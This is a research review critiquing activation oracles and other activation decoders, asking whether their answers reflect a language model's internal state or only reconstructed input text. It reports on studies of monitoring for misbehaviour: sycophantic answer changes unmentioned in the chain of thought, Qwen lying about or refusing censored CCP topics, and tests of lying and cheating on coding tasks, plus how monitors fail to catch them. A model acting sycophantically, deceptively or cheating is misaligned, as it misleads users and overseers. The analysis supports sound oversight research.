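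Jakkli and colleagues also ran two text baselines. A language model that saw only the probed tokens answered none of 181 cases correctly. When it also saw the user's prompt, it answered 51 correctly. They say that the oracle outperformed both baselines, but that text near the probed tokens explains a meaningful part of its success. They don't explain how they chose the 181 cases. If these were a random sample of the turning points, the second baseline's rate would be 28%, almost three times the oracle's. The claim that the oracle did better makes more sense if they were mostly cases it had already answered correctly. Neither baseline saw the reasoning between the prompt and the probed tokens, which is where one would look for the cause of a doubt about arithmetic.

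The oracle did better on a multiple-choice version of the task, in which it chose among four plausible descriptions of what the target was doing at a turning point, for example that it was undecided between two conflicting results. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw the same tokens as text. With only 15 questions, this is a difference of about three answers. The tokens were also little more than a punctuation mark and "Wait", so an oracle that merely recovered some of the earlier chain of thought should beat this baseline.

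The same baseline appears in a test of predicting neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought. On the next token, the oracle's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 0.38, compared with 0.30 for the text-only model. On the previous token, it was 0.45, compared with 0.20. The gap is wider for the previous token, and recovering earlier text is input reconstruction. These results are good evidence that the oracle gets information from activations that isn't in the probed tokens, and evidence that some of this information is nearby text.

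### Sycophancy and censored topics

For the sycophancy test, Jakkli and colleagues collected about 200 everyday moral dilemmas on which Qwen reliably changed its answer if the user hinted at a preference. They made ten prompts with the hint and ten without from these dilemmas. When the hint was present, Qwen's chain of thought justified the new answer without mentioning the user's preference. The oracle read activations from various points and answered questions such as whether the user had influenced the answer.

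The researchers scored the oracle by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With activations from the whole of the assistant's turn, the oracle reached 0.60. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but they measured this on the probe's training data, so it is probably too high. The oracle's result is also imprecise, because with one run for each of the 20 prompts, the standard error of an AUC near chance would be about 0.13.

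They describe this as a task where text inversion doesn't help. That is true of inverting the chain of thought, but the sycophantic runs were exactly those with a hint in the prompt. A decoder that recovered the hint from later activations could have separated the two groups without any information about how the target reached its answer, so a high score would have been ambiguous. The low score suggests that the oracle neither detected the hint's influence nor reliably recovered a hint from further back in the input.

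The test on censored topics added another control, in which the oracle received no activations. The same researchers had earlier found that Qwen3-32B knows facts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party but lies about them or refuses to discuss them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and knows the same facts, so it might reveal what the target was hiding without reading it from the activations. The researchers used three prompts, on the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs, and made three attempts to detect censorship on each. The oracle succeeded in five of the nine attempts with activations and in seven without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation as text succeeded in five, and on two of the topics it gave more detail about the censored material than the oracle did.

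Nine attempts are too few to rank the three conditions, but the oracle's success without activations shows that its answers here can come from the question and its own knowledge. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on questions about hidden information partly undid Qwen's reluctance to discuss these subjects. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later conference version, treats answering from the oracle's own weights as a separate confound from text inversion. The two confounds need different controls. Giving a baseline model the text shows what a reader could have inferred from it, and running the decoder without activations shows what it would have answered anyway. Chen and colleagues' relevancy score for SelfIE compares the decoder with and without activations one word at a time.

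### Hidden signal and wider windows

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), who include Nanda and Karvonen, argue that some of these tests made oracles look worse than they are. They found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the activations. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 20% for every sycophantic run and 10% for every honest one. It answers "No" each time, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 0.50, but its AUC is 1 because its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. They therefore recommend AUC for yes-or-no questions, and add that it varies less with the wording of the question.

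This doesn't fully answer the earlier sycophancy result, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC. The explanation could still hold if they computed the AUC from the oracle's written answers rather than its probabilities, but they don't say which they used. When computed from written answers, AUC is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so an oracle that always answers "No" scores 0.5. The two tests may also differ in their prompts and target models.

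An AUC of 0.83 shows that the oracle's probabilities carry a signal about sycophancy, but it can't show whether that signal comes from the target's reasoning or from recovered text. The text-only model also needs to be scored by AUC, since a copy of Qwen may also be biased toward answering "No".

Bauer and colleagues also object to giving an oracle too few activations. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens. The oracle matched the baseline, Qwen3-8B answering the same question with the full text, at about 20 tokens and outscored it at 50.

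This is a stronger result than beating a model that sees only "Wait", because the baseline had all the text that the oracle could have recovered. Even so, 2.10 out of 5 is a modest score. More activations contain more of the target's intermediate work but also make the text easier to reconstruct, and either could explain why the score is higher with more positions. Some of the oracle's lead could also come from its training, since it was trained to answer questions about a model's state and the baseline was not.

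They also built new training questions with text inversion in mind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. It was told to make the question hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. Replacing the LatentQA examples with these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The instruction should remove questions that only require copying nearby words. But a question that is hard for an outside reader may be much easier for a copy of the target, because the copy produces the same activations when it reads the text.

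### What a tie means

Suppose the target reads that Alice grew up in Lyon and has connected Lyon with France by its fifteenth layer. If a copy with unchanged weights reads the same sentence before the question, its activations over the sentence are identical to the target's. It therefore makes the same connection at the same layer and can use its own activation to answer "France".

A tie with such a copy removes one reason to believe that the decoder read the target's conclusion. But it isn't evidence that the decoder failed to read it, since the copy may have reached its own answer through the same internal state. The Llama3 results leave this question open for the LIT decoder. A tie does mean that the answer wasn't privileged under Li and colleagues' definition, because prompting was enough to get it.

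A tie between the decoder and a model from a different family would support a stronger conclusion. That model can't reproduce the target's activations, so the text and general knowledge must be enough to match the decoder's answers. If the model does worse, that may be only because it knows less about the subject or the target's habits.

Two methods with the same average accuracy may also get different items right. If each gets 64% right, they could succeed on exactly the same items or disagree on as many as 72% of them. Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts the items that only one method got right and checks whether these favour one side. It does not detect a difference when the two methods disagree often but equally in both directions. It would help to know how often LIT succeeded where the text-only model failed, and whether those successes recurred when the researchers repeated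 the evaluation. Consistent disagreement would suggest that the two methods got their answers in different ways.

### A twin trained on text

The fairest baseline for a fine-tuned decoder would be a model that starts from the same weights and trains on the same questions and answers, but receives the text instead of the activations. Any difference in performance between the two could then not be explained by training on the task or by learning to give brief answers.

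Bauer and colleagues compared their oracle with a text-only model early in their project and mention the result only in a footnote. The text-only model saw all the context up to the position of the activations, trained on the same objective as the oracle, and performed similarly. They give no scores and say they are too uncertain about the run to offer it as strong evidence. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama3 on the LatentQA questions with text in place of activations, but they used it to answer from text reconstructed from activations, not from the original text.

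Bauer and colleagues argue that oracles would still be useful for interpretability even if a twin matched them on every task. An oracle can test whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, while its twin shows only that a model can get the information from the whole text. They also mention using oracles to audit different models. But they accept that an oracle would be no more useful for monitoring than a twin that matched it. Someone who only wants to know whether a model is misbehaving could give the transcript to a trained copy and ignore the activations.

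*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests something close to such a twin on a larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to play an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. The observer shares the assistant's weights and reads the transcript. In half of its initial training examples, it predicted the assistant's behaviour, and in the rest it answered questions about a trait, such as talking like a pirate, that a hidden system prompt had given the assistant. Further training rewarded correct predictions about how the assistant would behave, including after changes to its prompt.

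On five tests that included sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's mean AUC was 0.907 and an activation oracle's was 0.796. GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read only the transcript, scored 0.828 without special training. The oracle had trained on different data, partly on reconstructing input text, so the gap between it and the observer doesn't isolate the effect of reading text instead of activations. In a closer comparison, an oracle trained on the data from the observer's first training stage scored 0.817, while the observer scored 0.899 on the same retrained assistant. The two still differ in training because the observer had a second stage. Some of the tests are also small, and the one for cheating on code has only 40 items.

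These results support the view that, for monitoring, a copy with the transcript can do at least as well as an oracle with activations. The oracle did better on a different task, answering questions about a reply the assistant had not yet written, such as its topic, opening words or format. It answered 71% of 489 questions correctly, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for GLM-5.3. This could mean that the target's plans are easier to read from activations than from text. But the oracle may have had more relevant practice, because its training included behaviour prediction and the questions came from the same project. The observer had also trained on predicting behaviour, though with different questions.

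To test whether shared weights matter, the researchers trained two larger models from other families on the observer's data. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647 on the monitoring tests, which the researchers take as evidence that access to the assistant's internals helps. But the two models may have been poor monitors for other reasons, since GLM-5.3 did far better than both with no training on that data. When the observer and GLM-5.3 both reasoned before answering, they scored almost the same, 0.823 and 0.822.

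The researchers also acknowledge that their observer may have learned to model the assistant's behaviour without reporting on its internal states, since the observer's training answers all came from visible outputs. The same uncertainty would apply to any twin that tied with a decoder. Its score would show how much a trained copy can get from the text, but not whether the copy used the activations it computed while processing that text.

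## Rebuilding the input from activations and answering from the rebuilt text

A text-only baseline is given the target's input, but a decoder works from activations. So input reconstruction can explain a decoder's score only if a language model can recover the text from activations in ordinary forward passes, without the token-by-token search that exact inversion relies on. Li and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. They trained one model to rebuild the input from activations, then gave only the rebuilt text to another model and asked it the question.

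### Rebuilding from every position

Li and colleagues trained the first model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of web text for research on search engines. The target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processed each passage. The inverter, another copy of the same model, received the target's layer-15 activations at every position and was trained to reproduce the passage. They reused the training code for LIT and changed only the desired output, so the inverter is in effect a LIT decoder with a single task. It learned so quickly that they stopped training early, after about one pass through the data.

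They then tested it on the texts from their first experiment, which covered topics such as currencies and athletes and were not in its training data. It scored 95.5 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words match the original and reaches 100 for an exact copy. In the examples they print, the only errors are a changed capital letter and a stray word such as "this".

Two models answered questions from the rebuilt text, without any activations. One was an ordinary Llama3, and the other was a copy fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions, with text in place of activations. The comparison with Patchscopes uses separate inverters, trained to receive only one activation. The last column below is for the more accurate of these inverters.

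| Relation | LIT, layer 15 | All positions, ordinary reader | All positions, fine-tuned reader | Patchscopes | One activation, ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Food and country | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete and position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
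| Product and company | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Star and constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

With activations from all positions, the ordinary reader averaged 0.64 and LIT 0.61. On every relation, the reader's score on the rebuilt text was within 0.01 of the same model's score on the original text.

At layer 15, LIT beat the rebuilt text by 0.10 on athletes' positions and 0.07 on their sports, although Li and colleagues write that the rebuilt text always outperforms the decoders at that layer. Poor reconstruction can't explain LIT's lead, because the ordinary reader did no better with the original text. LIT's training in brief answers may explain some of it. But the fine-tuned reader had trained on the same questions, and it did worse than the ordinary reader on both relations.

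Since the reconstruction is nearly verbatim, the fine-tuned reader is close to the text-trained twin that would make the fairest baseline. LIT clearly beat it on both athlete relations and on products, which might mean that LIT gets something from the activations that isn't in the text. However, fine-tuning seems to have made this reader worse at the task, so its scores can't show how well a model could answer from the text alone. Its accuracy on athletes' sports was about half that of the ordinary Llama3 on the same text. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Ministral, the fine-tuned reader lost much less on sports (0.77 compared with 0.83) but again lost heavily on positions and products.

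With Ministral, the ordinary reader scored significantly higher than LIT on sports and constellations, and significantly lower only on playing positions (0.55 compared with 0.59). Playing positions are therefore the only relation on which rebuilt text fell short for both models.

### Rebuilding from one activation

Recovering a text from one activation was much harder. Li and colleagues tried two inverters, Llama3 and the much smaller T5-Base, which they trained with code from earlier work on inverting text embeddings. Llama3's reconstructions had a BLEU score of 6.5, and T5-Base's had a score of 13.3. T5-Base was still improving when they stopped training it after two days, so these figures probably understate how much of a text can be recovered from one activation.

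With T5's reconstructions, the ordinary reader beat Patchscopes on currencies and products but scored well below it on both athlete relations and on constellations. Patchscopes had up to 32 attempts at each item, though. When it had only one, the reader scored higher on everything except constellations, where both were close to zero. But Patchscopes scored higher when Li and colleagues reran it, and the reader beat those scores only on currencies.

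The gap on athletes' sports has several possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. A single activation might make "basketball" easier to read than the name LeBron James, in which case a decoder could report the sport without recovering the name. There are also few sports to choose from, so one of 32 attempts may be right by luck. Or the gap may arise because the inverter was undertrained.

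### What a reconstruction may carry

In a footnote, Li and colleagues consider whether a reconstruction could contain information about the target's internal state, which the reader would then use. They think this is unlikely because they trained the inverter to reproduce the input exactly.

This is convincing for reconstructions from every position, which are so close to the original that they have little room for anything else, but less so for reconstructions from one activation. When an inverter can't recover the original words, its output will draw on whatever else the activation contains, including anything the target has inferred. One of the printed examples may show this. The original text was "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", and T5 produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are soccer stadiums, though the name Pizza Hut Park doesn't indicate the sport.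 The target's activation may have encoded that it was a soccer stadium, and T5 may have turned this information into the name of a more famous one. Earlier words in the text may also have mentioned the sport. A reader of T5's text could correctly answer which sport the team played, even though the stadium is wrong.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues note that the readers did reasonably well even though the reconstructions often missed key words, and suggest that the answers may not depend on those words. If so, the readers were either guessing common answers, such as "dollar" for a currency, or using clues in the words that replaced the right ones. Giving the reader a reconstruction from a different item in the same relation would measure the guessing. If the accuracy beyond guessing came from the target's conclusions, the one-activation results would overstate how much the input text can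 explain.

Li and colleagues also trained inverters on layer 7. The scores barely changed when the inverters used activations from all positions. With only one activation, the scores were mostly lower than at layer 15, which they take as a sign that information about the input may peak at layer 15. The target model may also have added facts of its own by layer 15 that end up in the reconstruction.

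### Whether decoders take this route

The all-positions experiment shows that layer-15 activations contain enough recoverable text to match LIT on most relations, and that a model built like LIT's decoder can learn to recover it, but LIT's decoder may not answer this way. The inverter was trained on millions of passages, while the decoder was trained on far fewer examples and wasn't trained to repeat its input. The decoder could have learned to recover text as a by-product, which is plausible given how quickly the inverter learned, or it could have learned to read some answers directly from the activations.

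Accuracy alone can't show whether a decoder reads the sport directly or first recovers the input text, but the decoder's mistakes might. Suppose an inverter, given a single activation, mistakes one athlete for another. A decoder that recovers text in a similar way should tend to give the wrong athlete's sport for the same activation, while a decoder that reads the sport directly should not. Li and colleagues report only accuracy and significance tests, so their results don't settle the question.

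### What activation oracles practise

There is a stronger case that activation oracles use recovered text, because their training rewards it directly. Karvonen and colleagues list the following mixture for their open-weight models:

| Task | Examples | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | The tokens before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, about a property of the text |
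| System prompts | 64,000 | An answer about the assistant's instructions |

Half of the text for the first task comes from web pages and half from chat conversations. The oracle receives a single activation in half of the examples and a run of up to 50 in the rest. It predicts earlier text half of the time and later text the other half. (Karvonen and colleagues give the maximum length of both the run and the prediction as 20 tokens in the main text and 50 in the appendix.) The tokens to be predicted never overlap with the probed ones, which they say forces the oracle to use information encoded in the activations. This does prevent the oracle from simply repeating the probed tokens, but predicting the tokens before them is input reconstruction, and about 300,000 examples are of this kind. For the oracle based on Claude Haiku 3.5, they left out later text, so all of its training on this task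 was reconstruction.

Predicting nearby text probably has more weight in training than its share of the examples. If predictions average about 25 tokens, the oracle learns to produce about 15 million tokens of nearby text, while each classification answer is a single word. When every token counts equally, nearby text makes up far more than 60% of the training signal.

Jakkli and colleagues describe the training mixture as 600,000 examples of nearby text from pretraining documents, 300,000 of extracting system prompts and 60,000 question-answer pairs. The first number is right, although half of that text is chat. The second apparently refers to the 336,000 classification examples, which don't involve system prompts, and the third to the 64,000 questions about system prompts. So only about 6% of the examples ask about instructions that may lie outside the probed text, while their description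 implies a third or more. The correct numbers strengthen their argument that the training favours text inversion.

The other two tasks do little to discourage it. The classification questions are about sentiment, tense, named entities and similar properties, which anyone with the text could determine. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that many become solvable by text inversion when the oracle receives the full sequence, so they gave it a single activation in two thirds of the examples. A model that could see the system prompts wrote the answers for that task. In every case, the correct answer depends on some text and not on how the target processed it. One classification dataset is about whether statements are true. If the target's belief is false, the oracle is marked right for giving the true answer and wrong for reporting that belief.

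In a post on the method, Anthropic describes a related risk. A model's activations may represent several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to predict demographics might learn to infer this from the clues. Training can't discourage the inference if the user really is Irish, because the oracle's answer is correct.

Still, training an oracle to recover text may also teach it other skills. Karvonen and colleagues trained one oracle on 400,000 examples of classification and system prompts, and another on 400,000 examples from the full mixture, 60% of which were nearby text. The second did better on most evaluations. With Qwen3-8B, the gains from using the full mixture instead of system prompts alone were especially large on tests whose answers are absent from the prompt, such as naming the secret word in Taboo. Predicting text may be a good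 way to learn how activations encode information in general, much as a language model learns other things from being pretrained to predict the next word.

The oracle can also recover text unlike the web pages and chats it was trained on, though imperfectly. On the chains of thought that Jakkli and colleagues used, it outperformed a text-only model by the widest margin on the previous token. They argue that inversion is a concern for any method that reads activations, but a more expected failure for oracles, which are explicitly trained to do it.

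Some of the oracle's mistakes also resemble those of the one-activation inverters. When the target was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, some of them identical, the oracle's answer described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", a standard textbook example of counting with repeated items. We would expect this mistake from a rough reconstruction of the input with the gaps filled by something familiar. But an oracle that had read only the concept of arranging repeated items could have made the same mistake.

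By late 2026, text inversion was well known enough that *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) called it "the usual objection" to methods of this kind. That paper describes inversion as answering without using the activation, which isn't quite right, since a decoder that never sees the text can only recover the text from the activation. Researchers still train decoders to do this. The oracle in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which judges whether a model believes it is being evaluated, follows the original training recipe. The Universal Activation Verbalizer, a newer decoder that *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses as a baseline, goes further by spending the whole first stage of its training on reconstructing the source text.

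The usual checks on training don't reveal the problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) followed the original recipe unchanged and tested its oracle on classification tasks the oracle had not seen. The oracle identified languages with 92.5% accuracy, news topics with 85.3%, and singular or plural with 84.1%, where chance was 50%. The paper concludes that the oracle learned to read activations in general. But all three are properties of the text, so an oracle that had only learned to recover the text would also pass.

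### Questions about text the target has yet to write

Bauer and colleagues tried to change what the training rewards. They argue that answers to the LatentQA questions are often hard to retrieve from activations, so training on them encourages little beyond text inversion, and guessing when the information is missing. The questions also concern details of a prompt that someone else wrote, rather than the target's own reasoning.

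They replaced these with questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about the later part of a chain of thought. The oracle gets activations from the first part only. Bauer and colleagues name two requirements for such questions: the text of the first part shouldn't give the answer away (targetedness), but the answer should plausibly be recoverable from that part's activations (solvability).

This change raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310 on AObench, a set of 11 tasks they assembled for testing oracles. In a separate test, they kept LatentQA and instead took the text for the prediction task from the target's own chains of thought, which raised the score only to 0.274. They had expected this to help because one can predict the rest of a web page from the preceding text, without knowing anything about the target's thinking. (They say that the original oracle trained only on web pages for this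 task, but Karvonen and colleagues report the half-and-half mixture.) All their changes together, including activations from five layers and a stronger injection, raised the score to 0.435.

An oracle can score higher on AObench without doing less text inversion. Some of the tasks are resistant to inversion, such as finding a Taboo model's secret word. But in one task the oracle has to give the numbers in an equation from that equation's activations, and in another it has to identify what kind of problem the target is working on. An oracle that got better at recovering text would improve on both. These two tasks make up half of the benchmark's hallucination score, which rose from 68.8% to 84.6% over the later changes, so part of that improvement could come from more accurate reconstruction.

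The new questions make the confound harder to exploit, but they don't remove it. An oracle can no longer answer by copying a nearby word. To answer from recovered text, it would have to recover the first part of the reasoning and then work out how the target would continue, perhaps over many tokens, before answering. If the activation already contains the target's next step, reading it directly should be easier, and training would then favour that. But if any competent model, or a copy of the target, would take the same next step, the oracle can still infer it from recovered text.

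The questions may not be hard to answer from the text. Sonnet had to judge their difficulty from the chain of thought alone. Bauer and colleagues advise others to check such questions with a text-only model, but they don't report filtering their own dataset that way. Sonnet also couldn't see the activations, so it may have written questions that can't be answered from them, which would encourage guessing just as LatentQA did. Bauer and colleagues report that the new questions initially made hallucinations more common, and suggest that the oracle was making more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. The rest of the training still rewarded reconstruction, because the oracle had to predict the text before and after its activations.

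If an oracle starts as a copy of its target, rewording the question can't rule out that it answers from rebuilt text. Apart from random sampling, the text so far and the target's weights determine what the target writes next. A copy that recovered the text perfectly could therefore in principle predict the continuation as well as the target could, whatever the question. Ruling this out requires a question whose answer depends on something the target has learned and the oracle has not.

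## Testing decoders on identical tokens with different histories

The simplest form of input reconstruction is to recover the words at the probed positions and answer from those alone. An experimenter can check whether a decoder does more than this by putting the same words after two different texts, or histories. For example, a model might write "so the answer must be 12" once after a sound calculation and once after a calculation it has begun to doubt. The decoder receives only the activations over the repeated words. If it recovers only those words, it should give the same answer both times, apart from variation due to random sampling. If its answers reliably differ, they must depend on something that the histories left in the activations.

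### Problems with a missing measurement

Jakkli and colleagues built 25 pairs of problems for a test of this kind, each with one complete and one incomplete problem. In one pair, the complete problem gives a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete one gives only its floor area. On the incomplete problems, the target's chain of thought showed confusion about what was missing. The researchers picked out 54 segments, such as "No, because it's a" and "That means we only need to", that don't reveal whether the problem is complete. They gave the oracle the activations over each segment and asked it whether the target was missing information.

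They also added a condition that matched the words exactly. The target still reasoned about the incomplete problem, but they replaced its words at the probed positions with those from the complete problem.

| Problem | Words at the probed positions | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

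The difference between the first two rows probably came from the wording, not from the oracle's ability to detect the target's confusion, because it disappears once the words match. In 53 of the 54 segments, the oracle gave the same classification for the complete problem and for the incomplete problem with copied words. If it had answered at random at these rates, the two would have agreed on only about 28. Its answers were therefore determined by something the two runs shared. The probed words are the obvious candidate, though the runs also shared a topic.

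According to the detailed results, the oracle correctly named the missing item in none of the 54 segments, though the post's summary gives one success. On the complete problems, every report of missing information was a hallucination.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* lists this task as one of three where text inversion cannot help. That holds if the decoder recovers only the probed words. But the incomplete problem and the target's confused reasoning both came before those words, so a decoder that recovered enough of the earlier text could have inferred that the pool's dimensions were missing. The oracle evidently didn't do this, and it didn't detect the confusion from the target's state either.

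However, the target may not have represented the missing information while processing these particular words. "That means we only need to" doesn't obviously require thinking about a pool's dimensions, and the copied words came from a run in which nothing was missing. A probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of activations could have shown whether there was anything for a decoder to read. Jakkli and colleagues trained such a probe for sycophancy but report none for this test. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for AObench, warn that oracles may be unable to extract the information. They also describe the target as not recognising that information is missing. If so, an accurate description of the target's state would not mention the gap.

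The segments were also only a few tokens long. Longer ones might have given a different result, since Bauer and colleagues' backtracking scores rose with the number of activations. Longer segments are harder to match word for word, but an experimenter can do it by copying the words, as in the third row.

### Changing the reasoning before the probe

In a second experiment, Jakkli and colleagues edited the target's earlier reasoning. They started with cases in which the oracle had correctly explained why the target was about to backtrack, then introduced a different mistake into the chain of thought to give the target a different reason to backtrack. They kept the probed tokens the same. Many edits made the target stop backtracking, or backtrack for a reason unrelated to the edit. The final set had 15 edited chains of thought from mathematics, logic, physics and other fields.

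The oracle correctly updated its answer in eight cases, gave the same answer as before in five, and changed to a wrong answer in two. All eight correct updates repeated a keyword from just before the probed tokens.

In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. It originally rewrote the product as (20 − 3)(20 + 3) = 400 − 9 = 391, then continued, "Wait, that's the same result!" The oracle received activations from only the full stop and "Wait," and answered that the assistant was exploring algebraic identities to simplify the multiplication. In the edited version, the target checks the last digit instead. Since 7 × 3 = 21, the product should end in 1, and 391 does. After the words "only checks the units digit", the target continues, "Wait, maybe check another digit." The oracle again received activations from only those two tokens, but answered that the model was uncertain about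 the result "beyond the last digit".

The oracle must have used information from outside the probed tokens, because neither a full stop nor "Wait," has anything to do with algebra or digits. But the edited text states the doubt outright in the sentence before the probe, so the oracle could have produced its answer for that text just by recovering that sentence. Its answer for the original text describes the method the target had just used, which doesn't explain the "Wait", because the target was reacting to getting the same result again.

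Repeating a keyword doesn't prove that the oracle recovered the text, though, because a model often doubts what it has just written, and an oracle that had read the doubt itself would often use the same words. Jakkli and colleagues say that repeating a nearby word may be the easiest way to explain why the target backtracked. They also note that they didn't exclude edited cases in which the text revealed the reason. A better edit would leave the last few sentences unchanged and move the mistake further back, or put a conspicuous keyword unrelated to the backtracking next to the probe.

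The seven failures are also hard to interpret. Jakkli and colleagues describe the oracle's answers in these cases as vague, and a vague answer can stay the same because it fits both versions.

### Activation Sensitivity and the swap test

Bauer and colleagues turned the identical-token design into a standard test called Activation Sensitivity, part of AObench. It takes activations from the same tokens in different contexts, gives them to the oracle, and checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. They call it a relatively clean test of whether an oracle uses more than surface patterns in the tokens, and report that their training changes significantly improved performance on it.

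A model card hosted by FriendliAI describes another oracle trained much like Bauer and colleagues' improved one, which reads activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It scores 0.911 on Activation Sensitivity, compared with 0.756 for an oracle trained with the original recipe. These are the developer's own results, and the two oracles differ in several ways. For example, the newer one receives activations from five layers instead of one, which may make earlier text easier to recover.

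Because the test rewards different answers whether or not they are correct, an oracle that made up a new answer for every small change in its activations would do very well. The newer oracle on the model card gives plausible but wrong answers at a rate of 0.754 on AObench's hallucination test, and its AUC for sycophancy is 0.557, lower than the older oracle's 0.648. Its AUC on AObench's version of the missing-information task is much higher, at 0.891 compared with 0.723. But Bauer and colleagues don't mention matching the words when they describe that task, so the oracle may be getting its answers from the text.

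The swap test checks whether an oracle's answer changes when the oracle receives activations from a meaningfully different context. It is a looser test because the words at the probed positions can change too. An oracle that ignores its activations and answers from its own knowledge fails, but one that copies the probed words passes easily.

Bauer and colleagues used the swap test to train oracles by reinforcement learning. A language model judged each answer on the swap test and on whether it was specific, insightful, not obviously wrong and responsive to the instructions. They report that this training improved results on some evaluations and worsened them on others, and they mostly blame the difficulty of getting a language model to judge oracle answers reliably. Even with a perfect judge, the swap test would reward an oracle for recovering more of the text, because different texts would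 then lead to different answers.

### Why different answers can still come from text

Attention carries traces of the earlier text into the activations over the repeated words, as in Nikolaou and colleagues' test with the sentence about a fox. A decoder that could fully recover the earlier text from these activations would pass any identical-token test. Released oracles can partly do this because they were trained to predict the text that precedes the activations they are given, and the 17 × 23 example is consistent with their doing so.

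The design is therefore more informative when a decoder fails. If its answers don't change when the target's state clearly does, it isn't reading that state. If they do change, the decoder may have read the target's state or recovered part of its history.

Moving the difference between two histories further back in the text makes text recovery harder but doesn't rule it out. If the weights are fixed, different activations in ordinary runs always come from different text. To change what the decoder receives without changing the text, an experimenter has to change the target model's weights or edit the activations directly.

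### Adding a pirate to the activations

Changing the activations is called steering. At a chosen layer, the experimenter adds a vector v that represents some concept, scaled by a coefficient α:

h_steered = h + αv

If the input never mentions the concept, a decoder that accurately reconstructs the input should not mention it either. With a small enough coefficient, the target's output barely changes, so the output doesn't reveal the concept.

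Jakkli and colleagues steered their target with a pirate vector at coefficients from 0 to 1 and asked the oracle five questions at each, such as "What is the model thinking about?" At 0.15, the target's reply was nearly the same as without steering. It thanked the user for asking about its day and said it didn't experience time quite as humans do. The oracle, however, described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea", feeling adventurous, and acting unusually cheerful and mischievous. A language model that read only the reply found no changes. At 0.5, the target greeted the user with "Ahoy, matey!" At 1.0, it produced only a string of fours, and the oracle's answers were empty.

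This is better evidence than any of the identical-token results that an oracle can report something absent from the text, since neither the question nor the reply mentioned the sea. But it covers only one concept, and Jakkli and colleagues quote none of the oracle's answers at coefficient 0, so we can't tell how often it would have mentioned adventure anyway. They also report no control with a random vector of the same length. The steered and unsteered replies differed slightly, which could have been avoided by copying the unsteered reply into the steered run.

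Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, used such controls in a related experiment. They fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had steered them and with what concept. The best model detected 95.5% of steering with concepts absent from its training and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models raised a false alarm on unsteered inputs. One model, Gemma 2 9B, correctly rejected random vectors of matched length 94% of the time. These models reported on themselves, so the results don't transfer directly to a separate decoder, but the same controls would work for one.

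### When the added vector resembles a word

Jakkli and colleagues don't explain how they made the pirate vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used a common method, recording the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar procedure with 50 randomly chosen words. Such a vector roughly captures how mentioning the word changes an activation, so adding it moves the activation toward what the target would have computed if the prompt had contained the word.

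A decoder that only recovers text could therefore detect the steering. Suppose it gives each word k the score u_k · h, where u_k is its learned vector for that word, and reports the words with the highest scores. Steering changes each score by α(u_k · v). If v is close to the vector for "pirate", that word moves up the ranking regardless of the target's input. The decoder would then report a word that wasn't in the input, using the same procedure it normally uses to recover the input text.

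The oracle may not need to recognise the word. It started as a copy of the target, and it adds the activation to its own vectors, which is the same operation as steering. The pirate vector may therefore push the oracle toward talking about the sea. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) calls this problem causal bypassing in models that report on their own activations. Adding a concept vector makes related words more likely, so a model may name the concept without detecting anything.

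Yes-or-no questions don't avoid the problem. *Detecting the Disturbance* found that steering shifted the model's answers to all such questions, and that this shift fully explained the model's apparent ability to detect steering. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a similar shift toward "Yes", although it may not occur in much larger models. A similar control for the oracle would be to ask it unrelated questions about the steered activations. If it mentions the sea when asked what language the text is in, the vector is probably steering the oracle.

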